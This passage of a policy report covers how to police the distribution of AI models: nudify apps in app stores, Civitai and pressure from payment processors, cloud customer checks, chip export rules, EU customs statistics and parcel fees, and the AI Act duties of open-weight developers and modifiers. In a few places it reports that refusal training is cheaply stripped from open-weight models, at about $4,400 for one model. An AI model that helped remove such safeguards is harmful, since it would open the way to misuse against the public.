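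When the researchers checked again in April, both stores were still approving such apps, and their search suggestions and advertisements sometimes led users to them, Campaign for Accountability announced. Typing "AI NS" into Apple's store brought up a suggestion for explicit video tools, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Thirty-one of the apps were rated suitable for minors. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

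Removal on notice worked quickly for the apps that somebody had reported, but not at all for the rest. Apple's review of apps before publication was less effective than one would expect from its rejection figures. An app of this kind can look like a photo editor until a user asks it to undress someone, so a reviewer who checks only its description will miss that function. Both companies could easily have found many of the apps, since the researchers did so by searching the stores for words like "undress". The stores also earned money from the apps, which weakened their incentive to remove them, a problem economists describe in marketplaces.

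The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, in force since 2 December 2026, applies to anyone who places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers of general image generators must also build in adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, 2026, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*).

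The ban mainly addresses the companies that make and use these systems, but it should help with app stores too. A complaint can now cite a specific prohibition, a much stronger basis than Berlin had when it reported DeepSeek's app over data transfers. Apple's and Google's stores are also large enough to have the same duty to assess risks that Temu was fined €200 million for breaching.

The ban applies less clearly to model hubs. The Act's preamble treats a model as only one component of a system, which also needs something like a user interface. An image model that makes fake nudes and is hosted on a hub only as a file may therefore fall outside the ban until somebody builds it into an app. The guidelines should settle this, because otherwise hubs will keep supplying these models while authorities pursue the apps built on them.

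### Civitai and the payment firms

Civitai, based in Boise, Idaho, is a site where people share altered versions of image models such as Stable Diffusion. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that users found it easier than Hugging Face because they could see at a glance what pictures each model made. Beginning in 2023, the technology news site 404 Media repeatedly showed that people used Civitai to make sexual images of others without their consent. Stripe was processing payments for sites of this kind at the time, although it refused business from the adult industry, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*.

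Pressure from payment firms was one reason Civitai, a model hub, tightened its content rules in 2025. In April it banned content showing incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, and stopped people making money from the likenesses of real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It lost its card processor anyway, and from 23 May users could not buy its on-site currency by card. That week Civitai removed every model and image depicting a real person. It explained in its *Policy Update* (2025) that new payment partners required this before they would continue talks. It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

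After about a month of pressure from payment firms, Civitai removed content depicting real people, which two years of bad publicity had not made it do. The payment firms didn't have to examine any models themselves, since they could make Civitai do it. But the removal also covered harmless pictures, including those rated suitable for children, and as worded it would cover a model that someone had made of their own face. Nobody outside the negotiations could see the payment firms' conditions or appeal against them. British law allows a court to issue an order to a payment firm, which would take longer but would come with reasons.

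Users also organised to preserve the models, re-uploading more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Others went to a rival site, Tensor.Art, which announced its own limits in July 2025, again because of payment firms. Catenaa's *Civitai Adds Crypto After Card Ban on AI Content* (2025) reported that Civitai had begun to accept cryptocurrencies, including Ethereum and Dogecoin. Civitai did not bring back the models of real people, which suggests that it still wanted ordinary card customers.

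### Identifying cloud customers

Model hubs and app stores encounter a model only when its developer releases it, but a cloud provider may have had the developer as a customer for months by then. Because the provider bills for the computing, a developer would find it hard to hide a training run that costs millions of dollars from it. If the provider also had to verify its customers' identities, an authority could learn the name of a developer that has not signed any voluntary commitments or published anything.

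In January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, that would have made American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report large AI training runs that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal followed a 2021 executive order that told the Commerce Department to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers. Lawfare compared it to the checks that banks make against money laundering, and warned that it might worry allies about privacy and their dependence on American companies.

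i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that the proposal didn't clearly define an adequate identity check and ignored which companies hold customers' information. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim but argued that the rule would not work. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the proposal as unfinished in March 2025, and no final rule or withdrawal seems to have followed. The President renewed the underlying state of emergency in March 2026, so the proposal still has a legal basis.

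Washington has since concentrated on China.

| Measure | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification proposal, 2024 | American cloud providers verify foreign customers and report large training runs | Apparently never made final |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department license remote use of controlled chips | Passed the House 369 to 22 in January 2026; lapses in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it |
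| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing to companies based in China and other listed countries | In force since 19 November; open to comment until 19 January 2027 |

Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the US Commerce Department did not regard cloud services as exports. The department's November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), avoids this problem by controlling the chips. Data centres and chip exporters must check their customers' identity and ownership, but services that only recommend products or posts are exempt.

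The rule applies above 12 million units of processing performance, the American government's measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. On the earlier assumptions about speed, 760 chips could do 10^23 operations in four days but would need just over a year for 10^25. According to Tan, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech rented some 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, which would be about seven times the limit. Data centres that already serve such customers must have a licence by 17 February 2027.

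None of this requires a safety test. The rule depends on where a customer's headquarters are, so a supplier needs a licence to serve a careful Chinese laboratory but not the Toronto firm from the earlier example. Evasion is also likely. Tan noted before the rule came out that customers can hide behind shell companies or VPNs and spread their training over several sites. The rule addresses the spreading of training by adding together data centres that work as one.

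Cloud providers would bear most of the cost of checking customers, and Tan warns that this could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips. A much narrower duty would be enough for safety purposes. Providers could verify only customers who rent enough computing to pass 10^23 or 10^25 operations, which would exempt nearly everyone who rents a server to run a website.

### How hubs differ from shops

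Hugging Face earns its money from paid accounts, hosting and services for businesses, and earns nothing from most downloads. Unlike Temu, it doesn't collect a sales fee that could pay for inspections, so if a rule required them, the money would have to come from elsewhere.

A model hub might be better compared to a library that also lends out some machinery. Most of what people post is experiments, university projects and small variations on other models, which nobody expects to meet the standard of a finished product.

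A model hub is also easier to replace than an online shop, because anyone with a copy of a model can share it, while a physical product such as a charger still has to come from a supplier. In March 2023, Meta's first Llama model spread by BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator, about a week after Meta had offered it to approved researchers. That September, Mistral chose to publish its own first model as a BitTorrent link.

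### What open-source developers say

In July 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and several other organisations asked EU lawmakers not to regulate developers merely for building AI components together and posting them publicly. EU law has partly accepted this view. According to the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices, simply hosting a product on an open repository doesn't count as making it available on the market.

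The main argument against placing duties on model hubs is that a hub can't know what a model will do. The same weights can help a student debug a program or a criminal write malware, and the hub sees neither use. This is a strong argument against requiring hubs to check everything they host, but a weak one against requiring them to respond to well-founded complaints. It is even weaker for files with one obvious purpose, such as an image model trained on a named woman's photos and advertised as making nudes of her.

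Developers also worry that these duties would hinder safety research. The method that failspy used to strip refusals from Llama 3 came from researchers who published it to show how fragile safety training is, and a cautious hub might have deleted their work along with the modified models. Hubs can restrict access instead. Hugging Face already lets uploaders require people to apply before downloading. In June 2022 it restricted access to GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTube presenter had trained on posts from 4chan, before disabling downloads altogether. Restrictions still allow access for researchers who identify themselves, but criminals can apply under false names.

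A third worry is that liability would leave model sharing to firms like Microsoft, because only rich companies could afford the legal risk. Etsy made a similar argument about marketplaces in California, and it was probably right. Exempting small hubs would only move the problem to them, since uploaders can switch sites in an afternoon. Giving every hub the same light duty would be better than giving large hubs a heavy one.

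The argument that bans are futile because banned models reappear elsewhere has the best evidence behind it. Thousands of models banned from Civitai reappeared on Hugging Face, which had no matching rule that year. But Hugging Face lacked Civitai's gallery of sample pictures, which had made the models easy to use. Nobody has measured how many people used them before and after, so it is unclear how much the move reduced the harm. The move would probably have made no difference to someone determined to get malware.

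Together, these objections defeat strict liability for free hosting, but they still allow lighter duties, such as removing illegal models promptly after a proper notice, blocking identical copies, and identifying the uploaders of popular models. A hub that ignored a valid order would be liable for that failure, but not for everything its users post.

The objections are much weaker when a hub or cloud provider runs the model itself, because it then charges for each use, can filter requests and can switch the model off for everyone at once. Amazon and Microsoft both began offering DeepSeek's R1 on their own servers in January 2025. Such a provider knows which model it is selling and who is buying it, and has enough money to test the model.

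## Using customs and border controls

Most AI models never pass through customs, which limits the use of border controls to enforce safety rules against foreign sellers. Customs authorities can hold physical goods without the sender's cooperation, but even for products such as toys, this works less well than it might seem.

### How customs stop an unsafe product

Suppose a trader in Shenzhen posts a €6 doll to a buyer in Lyon, and the parcel enters the EU at a Belgian airport. Customs would deal with it in stages:

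1. They receive data in advance. Before the plane lands, the carrier tells them who is sending the parcel, who is receiving it and what it contains.
2. Software compares the data with risk profiles, which are sets of warning signs, such as a cheap toy from a trader whose goods customs have refused before. Most parcels match no profile and go straight through.
3. Officers check the parcels that do match. They usually start with the documents, may then open the box, and send a few products to a laboratory.
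4. If the doll looks dangerous, or lacks the required warnings or a responsible person in the EU, customs suspend its release.
5. They refer it to the market surveillance authority, which decides whether the doll meets the rules. Under the EU's 2019 regulation, customs must let the doll go unless the authority asks them within four working days to keep holding it.
6. Customs then release the doll or refuse it entry. The authorities can have a dangerous one destroyed.

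The four-day limit protects honest traders from administrative delays, but laboratory tests often take longer, so the authority has to request more time based on a suspicion.

Vague data also weakens the process. The six-digit product code that covers dolls also covers tricycles and jigsaw puzzles, so customs can't use it to find a doll that another country has already judged unsafe. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, sellers have also had to declare a product identifier since 1 November 2026, which should let customs identify such a doll.

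### One control for every 15,000 items

In 2025 EU customs released nearly six billion items and carried out 387,588 checks on whether products met EU rules, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs*, which draws on the European Commission's annual report. They suspended 205,888 items and refused 58,391. An item is roughly one line on a customs declaration, so a parcel of ten identical T-shirts and a container of identical dolls each count as one item.

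| Year | Items released | Controls | Controls per million items | Refusals | Refusals per million items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.5 billion | 305,143 | 203 | 29,798 | 20 |
| 2024 | 4.8 billion | 392,529 | 82 | About 64,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 6 billion | 387,588 | 65 | 58,391 | 9.7 |

Customs made 27% more controls in 2025 than in 2022 and refused almost twice as many items, but imports quadrupled. To check the same share of imports as in 2022, customs would have needed about 1.2 million controls. The Brussels Times' *Only 82 per million products entering EU are checked for compliance* provides the earlier counts of controls, and the Law Society of Ireland's *China tops refusal list as low-value imports rise* provides the 2024 refusals.

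Nearly all of the growth came from online shopping. According to the European Commission's *Goods bought online*, items worth less than €150 make up about 97% of imports by number but only 2.1% by value, and cost less than €9 on average. Half an hour of an officer's time probably costs the state more than one of these items is worth.

If 1% of the six billion items were unsafe, customs caught about one in a thousand of them (58,391 refusals out of 60 million unsafe items). If 10% were unsafe, customs caught about one in ten thousand. Both figures overstate the share caught by treating every refused item as unsafe, although some only lacked the right papers. They also assume that customs count refusals and imports in the same unit, and they leave out dangerous goods that other authorities later found in shops or homes.

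Refusal rates also vary widely between countries. Agence Europe's *European customs overwhelmed by unprecedented influx of small non-compliant parcels* reports the Commission's finding that some member states refused fewer than 0.1 products per million in 2024, against an EU average of 13. Goods released in one member state can circulate in all of them, so a trader with a dangerous product has good reason to bring it in where checks are weakest.

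### The 2025 joint operation

From April to June 2025, customs and market surveillance authorities across the EU checked 20,000 toys and small electronic products bought online from abroad. The European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action* (2026) reports that more than half broke EU product rules. Laboratories tested a selection of the products and found 84% of those tested dangerous.

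The announcement does not give the number of products tested in laboratories, and the selection was probably targeted, so the 84% rate does not apply to all 20,000 products. If the laboratories tested 1,000, for example, they found 840 to be dangerous, about 4% of everything the officers examined.

The second phase, from October to December, covered 11,338 products of other kinds, according to EU Reporter's *Protein powder, sunglasses, moisturiser*. Of nearly 6,000 cosmetics, 65% broke the rules, as did 60% of more than 2,000 pieces of protective equipment, such as bike helmets and life vests. Officers also checked almost 3,500 food supplements. Many of the faults were missing labels or documents, though some products contained banned ingredients. Of the failing protective equipment, 91% came from China, but the United States was narrowly the largest source of failing supplements.

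The operation covered only a few types of product, and officers chose what to check, so it can't support the Commission's conclusion that most goods sent directly to EU consumers break EU rules. But it does show that when officers look hard at these types of product, they find far more violations than the ordinary refusal rate suggests. In ordinary controls in 2024, officers refused 16% of what they checked, according to European Newsroom's *EU report*.

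### A charge on every parcel

The EU's quickest response was to make cheap parcels more expensive. Goods worth up to €150 used to enter free of customs duty. Since 1 July 2026 the EU has charged €3 for each type of product in such a parcel, so the duty is €3 for two copies of one book and €6 for two goods with different product codes, according to the Estonian Tax and Customs Board's *New customs reform brings wide-ranging changes*. The seller or its representative normally pays. On 1 November the EU added a handling fee of €2 for each type of product, whatever the parcel's value, to help pay for checks. The two charges add more than half to the price of an average item, which is worth under €9.

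The EU's duty on small parcels raised €224 million in seven weeks at Belgium's main entry point alone, from about 75 million charges, or 1.5 million a day, according to The Irish Times' *EU’s small parcel fee targeting Chinese goods leads to drop in imports* (2026). The number of parcels has fallen by 64% since July according to Van Dessel's *EU to introduce handling fee on small parcels coming into the bloc* (2026), and by 60% over three months according to Euronews' *EU to impose €2 fee on all packages entering the bloc* (2026).

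If imports stayed 60% lower for a year, at 2.4 billion items, and customs authorities carried out as many controls as in 2025, they would check about 160 items per million. That is two and a half times the 2025 rate but still below the 2022 rate. The fall in imports may not last. Some sellers probably shipped stock before July, and others may have started sending goods in bulk to EU warehouses, which would make them easier to inspect.

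Neither charge depends on whether a product is safe. A lamp that will catch fire incurs the same €5 as a safe one, so if it is cheaper to make, it stays cheaper.

### Treating platforms as importers

The customs reform that the Council and the European Parliament agreed on 26 March 2026 goes further. Until now, responsibility for an online order from outside the EU has fallen largely on the buyer and the carrier, and neither knows how the factory made the doll. The reform makes the seller or the platform a deemed importer, a business that the law treats as the importer although the buyer ordered directly from abroad. The European Parliament's *Deal reached on Union Customs Code reform* lists what a deemed importer must do:

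- give customs the data they need;
- pay or guarantee the charges;
- make sure that the goods comply with EU law.

A company that repeatedly ignores the rules can be fined 1% to 6% of the value of the goods it imported in the previous twelve months. In the most serious cases, authorities can also restrict access to its platform, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets non-EU platforms with strict customs reforms and penalties overhaul* (2026).

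This moves the check from the parcel to the business. If customs refuse one €9 doll in a thousand as unsafe, the seller loses less than a cent per doll on average and has little reason to change. A fine of 1% to 6% equals 9 to 54 cents on every €9 item the platform brought in that year, safe or unsafe, which gives the platform a financial reason to run a system that keeps unsafe dolls out.

Checking how marketplaces vet their sellers is also a far smaller job for inspectors, because four marketplaces account for more than 90% of low-value consignments. According to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes historic agreement* (2026), platforms will have to report each sale to a central EU database, the Customs Data Hub, as soon as it happens, so that customs can react before the goods arrive. If a doll failed a laboratory test, for example, the authority could use the database to find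 buyers whose dolls had not yet arrived.

The reform also improves on the AI Act's rules for authorised representatives. A deemed importer without an office in the EU needs a representative there with a special customs status, which customs authorities grant only to businesses with a good record and sound finances. The aim is to keep out shell companies. The AI Act requires no such vetting of a foreign model provider's authorised representative.

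The law came into force in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026), but officials can't use most of it yet. The Data Hub should be ready for online sales in July 2028, and the accounting firm EY says the deemed importer's role starts the same month. The new EU Customs Authority in Lille should start work in 2027 and will coordinate risk management across the EU, which could help with the countries that refuse almost nothing.

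Platforms can still do the job badly, as the Commission provisionally found that Temu did. It is also unclear how far being an importer for customs purposes would make a platform liable to an injured buyer, though the delayed European Product Act may settle this.

### What crosses the border when the product is a model

The controls described above all depend on a physical object that an officer can hold. Whether an AI model comes with one depends on how it reaches its users.

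| How the model arrives | What customs can hold | What they can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a toy that contacts a remote server | The toy | The model, which the maker can replace later |
| Stored on a device | The device, with one version of the model | Later updates |
| On a hard drive in the post | The drive, at least in theory | Copies sent online |
| As a download or an online service | Nothing | The whole transaction |

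Talking toys are a good example of the first kind. The toy may contain little more than a microphone, a speaker and a radio chip, and it sends the child's words to a model on a server that could be anywhere. Customs can stop a toy that lacks the CE mark or breaks the EU's security rules for internet-connected radio equipment, which have applied since August 2025, but officers can't tell by inspecting it how it will answer a child.

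In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, had told testers where to find knives and matches and had talked about sex. OpenAI, whose model the bear used, cut off FoloToy's access within days. FoloToy stopped selling the bear but soon resumed sales after what it called a safety review. OpenAI's decision also affected bears that had already been sold, which no customs service could have done.

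Customs will get better documents to check. From August 2028, businesses that import products containing high-risk AI systems, such as some medical devices, will have to verify that the maker has assessed the system and appointed a representative. From August 2030, the EU's new toy rules will require a digital product passport, which customs can check by computer. These documents will help by showing that somebody takes responsibility for the product, but the maker can still change the model after the toy has cleared customs.

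### Downloads and the word "articles"

A 2015 ruling by the Federal Circuit, the appeal court that handles patent and trade cases, is an obstacle to using American trade law to stop a model that arrives over the internet. The case, *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. International Trade Commission*, involved a company that made transparent braces. ClearCorrect scanned patients' teeth in the United States and sent the scans to an affiliate in Pakistan, which designed a series of tooth positions and sent them back as digital files. ClearCorrect then printed models of the teeth from the files and moulded the braces on them.

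A competitor, Align Technology, held patents on the process and complained to the International Trade Commission (ITC). Under Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930, the ITC can act against unfair practices in the importation of "articles". In 2014, the ITC decided that digital files were articles and that ClearCorrect had to stop importing them.

The appeal court reversed this by two votes to one. It looked at dictionaries from around the time Congress wrote the law and found that "articles" meant "material things". It also relied on the purpose of Section 337, which is to stop goods at the border. Customs officers can enforce an order against a box of braces but cannot turn back a digital file. Judge Pauline Newman dissented, arguing that Congress had written the statute broadly enough to cover new kinds of trade.

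The court distinguished data on a physical medium, such as a disk or thumb drive, from data sent online. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, so it would fit on a thumb drive. American customs might be able to stop the drive, but not the same file sent online.

The ruling probably still stands even though American courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of laws, because the judges found this law clear. It binds the ITC only under Section 337. Unless Congress changes the wording, an American AI company that accuses a foreign rival of copying its model can't ask the ITC to block the downloads, though it could try to block imports of a device containing the copied model.

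The EU's AI Act covers downloads, so the AI Office has the legal basis to act on them that the ITC lacked. But it has no border officers to enforce its orders.

### Duties on electronic transmissions

Another idea is to tax downloads at the border as the EU now taxes parcels. Since 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had repeatedly agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The last extension expired at the end of March 2026, after ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, failed to renew it. The WTO's General Council later took no decision on the lapsed moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026) found no progress in the talks by October.

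Sixty-seven WTO members have their own agreement on electronic commerce, which bars such duties between them. The United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan have questioned the agreement's status in the WTO, while China and Singapore have defended the interim arrangements, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). A country outside the group can now charge a duty on foreign AI services without breaking the moratorium, unless it has promised otherwise in another trade deal.

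This changes very little for safety. The moratorium only covered duties, so it never stopped a country from banning a dangerous model or requiring tests. A 10% duty would collect nothing on free weights, which are the hardest models to control, and it would be $2 on a $20 subscription however safe the model was. Since the transaction doesn't pass through a customs post, the government would have to collect the money from the foreign company or its payment firm, which could be as hard as collecting a fine.

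A requirement to declare digital imports might be more useful than a charge on them, because authorities would learn which models were arriving. The AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models to notify the Commission, without involving customs officers.

### Orders against unnamed sellers

One idea in Section 337 could help with anonymous uploaders. An ITC order usually keeps out only the goods of the companies named in the case. If such an order would be too easy to evade, or if many sellers are breaking the law and are hard to identify, the ITC can issue a general exclusion order. Customs must then refuse every infringing copy of the product, whoever sends it.

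Such an order applies to the product, so a seller cannot avoid it by opening a new company under another name. For AI, a court could name a specific dangerous model and order every hub and cloud provider with an office in the country to stop supplying it, no matter who uploaded the copy. The person behind the "nightjar" account in the earlier example could then not get around the order by reposting the model under a new name.

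A customs officer can compare a handbag with a photograph, but an AI model is harder to describe in an order. Matching a model's digital fingerprint would catch only exact copies, so the order would have to cover anything derived from the original, and the hub would have to recognise those derivatives. Too broad a description would also catch researchers' harmless variants. Lawmakers who copy the idea should also require, as the ITC does, an investigation before any order is issued and proof from the complainant that an order against named companies would not be enough.

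### Export controls on chips

Border controls matter to AI developers earlier, when they need chips. Under the assumptions used earlier for training costs, the Toronto firm's $7 million training run would need about 1,600 chips for three months. Those chips would fill about 200 servers weighing about 130 kilograms each, which customs officers could find much more easily than a 140-gigabyte file. The United States has required licences for exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it extended licensing to some data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies.

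American export law covers software sent abroad electronically, so exporting a model can require a licence even though import law doesn't treat the same file as an "article". In January 2025 the Biden administration used export law to propose licences for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The rule would not have covered open-weight models, because American export controls generally exempt software that its maker has published.

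A government could make a chip licence conditional on safety, for example by requiring the buyer to let outsiders test its models before release. A developer that needs more chips next year would have a strong reason to comply. No country seems to have done this. Existing controls, such as the November rule on data centres, depend mostly on where the buyer is based rather than how careful it is.

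A safety condition could not affect chips that a developer already owns, and smugglers would evade it as they evade the present controls. It would also miss a firm that rents its computing, as the Toronto firm probably would, unless the cloud provider had to pass the condition on to its customers. Only a few governments could impose such a condition. Nvidia designs its chips in California and has most of them made in Taiwan, so the EU would first have to persuade the US government.

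## Reaching open-weight models after release

By the time an authority worries about an open-weight model, thousands of people may already have the files, and neither a customs officer nor a model hub can get them back. The authority has to act before the developer publishes the weights, or find someone downstream whom it can identify, locate and penalize.

### Why a recall doesn't work

When a toaster is found to be a fire hazard, the maker knows roughly how many it sold, shops take it off their shelves, and owners can return theirs for a refund. Even so, the CPSC told a workshop in 2017 that consumers had returned, repaired or destroyed only about 6% of the recalled products in their homes. Unlike toasters, model weights don't wear out, and anyone with a copy can make more.

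Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them exactly, run the model on a computer with no internet connection, and alter it, including the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the House committees' November report, says that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, refused roughly 95% of requests in testing, and that an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut that rate to between 3% and 6%.

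Developers also modify open-weight models and release them under new names. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that Hugging Face held more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen in March 2026. If Alibaba withdrew Qwen, most people who had already downloaded one of those models could keep using it.

On 11 September 2026, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about OpenAI, which can switch off its own service. The same order to DeepSeek could make it take down its weights and warn users, and could help persuade hubs to delete their copies, but it would not remove copies that people had already downloaded to their own computers.

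A requirement can still take effect at five moments.

| Moment | Who has to comply | Main EU rule | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer | AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Safety duties cover only models with systemic risk |
| At the hub | The hub | Digital Services Act: act on notice of illegal material | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| On alteration | Whoever alters the model | Duties as a provider after a large alteration | Cheap alterations, including the removal of safeguards |
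| On integration | The firm that builds the model into a product | Transparency rules and product liability | People who run the model privately |
| On purchase | The buyer | No general rule; public buyers can set conditions | Everyone who doesn't sell to the buyer |

As the earlier discussion of takedowns showed, hubs can do little beyond blocking new downloads. Interventions at the other four moments differ a good deal in what they can achieve.

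### What open developers owe before release

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer that uploads a model to a public hub is its provider, and hosting the file doesn't make the hub a provider. DeepSeek therefore has duties under the AI Act from the day it publishes a new model, even if it never sells anything in Europe.

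The Act excuses some open developers from three of those duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, writing information for integrators, and appointing an authorised representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because published weights reveal little about what went into them.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the model's architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, alter and pass on the model, and the developer can't make money from that access. Under the European Commission's reading, a model loses the exemption if its licence:

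- allows only research or non-commercial use;
- requires a separate licence above some number of users;
- charges businesses while letting academics in for free;
- makes people hand over personal data for purposes other than security.

Many models described as open fail this test. Meta's Llama licences require any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so their developers would lose the exemption too. An official can check whether a model passes by reading its licence. A foreign developer whose model fails must appoint a representative, which gives the authority a contact.

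A developer can impose safety conditions without losing the exemption. The guidelines allow a licence to forbid uses that pose a serious risk to the public, provided the restriction is proportionate, and they allow developers to verify who is downloading the model. EU law therefore lets a developer check its users even if its model is open source.

The exemption disappears when a model poses systemic risk, which usually depends on the 10^25 limit. Its provider then has the same duties as Google, however open the licence. *DeepSeek*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicted that the status of DeepSeek's R1 model would be one of the AI Office's first important decisions under the Act. DeepSeek said that it trained V3, the model underneath R1, with about 2.8 million hours of chip time. On this report's earlier assumptions about chip speed, that is about 4 × 10^24 operations, well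 under the limit. The extra training for R1 probably didn't close the gap. If so, DeepSeek would have to provide only a copyright policy and a data summary for R1, and for a model from early 2025 those aren't due until August 2027.

The Commission can learn early about models above the limit, because its guidelines tell developers to estimate their computing before the main training run starts and to notify it within two weeks if they expect to cross 10^25 floating-point operations. Developers cannot avoid the classification by promising good safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of the duty to reduce risk and says the risk itself remains. This is the right approach for open-weight models, because people can remove the safeguards after release.

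A test of an open-weight model should therefore assume the safeguards are gone. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could make of it. It concluded that the result stayed below its own danger threshold. The AI Act doesn't specify such a test, but the AI Office could reasonably ask for one under the duty to evaluate.

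The Act also doesn't require developers to get permission before publishing a model. If a notified model looks dangerous, the Commission has to evaluate it, request changes and possibly argue about them, and the developer can publish it at any point in that process. Once it is published, nobody can retrieve it.

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 suggests an easy improvement. The company sold access to the model for 11 days before it published the weights, and the British and American institutes published preliminary tests in that time. If the AI Office asked for a gap of, say, two months between the two steps for the strongest models, outsiders could run proper tests while the developer could still decide not to publish the weights.

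### When someone alters a model

As the "nightjar" account showed, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission treats that share as a guide to the underlying test, which is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

The person altering a model often doesn't know how much computing the original took. In that case, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. At the prices assumed earlier, that much computing costs about $4.6 million and $46,000, respectively.

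Removing the safeguards from Z.ai's model cost $4,400, which would have bought about 3 × 10^21 operations if all of it had been spent on computing. That is a thousandth of the threshold at which modifying a model with systemic risk makes someone a provider.

But the one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying test mentions systemic risk. A model that refuses 95% of requests and one that refuses 5% plausibly differ in systemic risk, so the Commission could try to treat the person who published the second as its provider. That person would have a good defence, because the Commission tells modifiers in its FAQ that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass one-third. However, the guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Commission has promised to review them. A second criterion, covering anyone who republishes a systemic-risk model with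 its safeguards removed, would close the legal gap. It would help only where the authority can find the person, and it would need an exception for security researchers.

The guide already applies to a well-known product. Anysphere, an American company, built its Composer 2 coding model on a base model from Moonshot. In March 2026 Lee Robinson of Anysphere said that only about a quarter of the computing used for the finished model went into the base. If so, Anysphere used three times as much computing as Moonshot, which is nine times the one-third guide, and is the provider of Composer 2 wherever it offers the model in the EU. The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications would exceed the guide, but it expected the number to grow. Companies now spend far more on the later stages of training than they did then, so the number probably has grown.

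A modifier's duties are narrower than the original developer's. It must document the change and the new training data, and its copyright policy covers only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, so does the new one, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

### When a firm builds a model into a product

An integrator is normally responsible for its own product, while the developer is responsible for the model. For example, if a Chinese company offers a model in the EU and a Danish firm builds it into an app, the Chinese company is the model's provider and the Danish firm is the app's provider.

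If a developer supplies a model to an American firm in America, and that firm then sells a product containing it in the EU, the Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market at that point and the developer as its provider. But if the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside products meant for the EU, the firm that built the product becomes the provider of the model as well as the product.

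The firm would have to provide a summary of training data it has never seen and a copyright policy for work it didn't do. If the model had systemic risk, the firm would also have to run the safety tests. In effect, the rule would push most integrators to choose another model.

Developers can use a licence clause to pass their European duties to their customers, but only if the clause clearly excludes the EU. The licences for some of Meta's Llama models that handle images withhold permission from people and companies based in the EU, but let Europeans use products that someone else has built with those models. That doesn't clearly exclude the EU, so Meta would probably remain the provider, with those duties.

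The new Product Liability Directive applies more directly to the integrator. It exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a volunteer who posts a model isn't liable under it to anyone the model injures. But when a business builds that software into a product and sells it, the Directive's preamble makes the business liable for defects in the software, while the volunteer stays exempt. The business can't avoid this liability by proving that the fault was in a component it got for free. It can also be liable later if it controls the product's updates and fails to provide one needed for safety.

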